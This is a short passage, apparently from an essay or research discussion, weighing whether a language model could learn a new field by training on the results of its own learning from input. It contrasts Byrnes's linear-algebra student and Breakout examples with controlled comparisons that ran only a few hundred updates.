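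A harder question is whether a language model could acquire knowledge of a new field by the proposed method of learning from its input and then training on the results. It could progress as Byrnes's student of linear algebra does if each update let it get slightly more from the same textbook. But if it gets nothing useful from the book at first, it has nothing to train on. The controlled comparisons cannot settle this, because their tasks did not require learning a new field and their longest runs made a few hundred updates, far fewer than the million in Byrnes's Breakout example.
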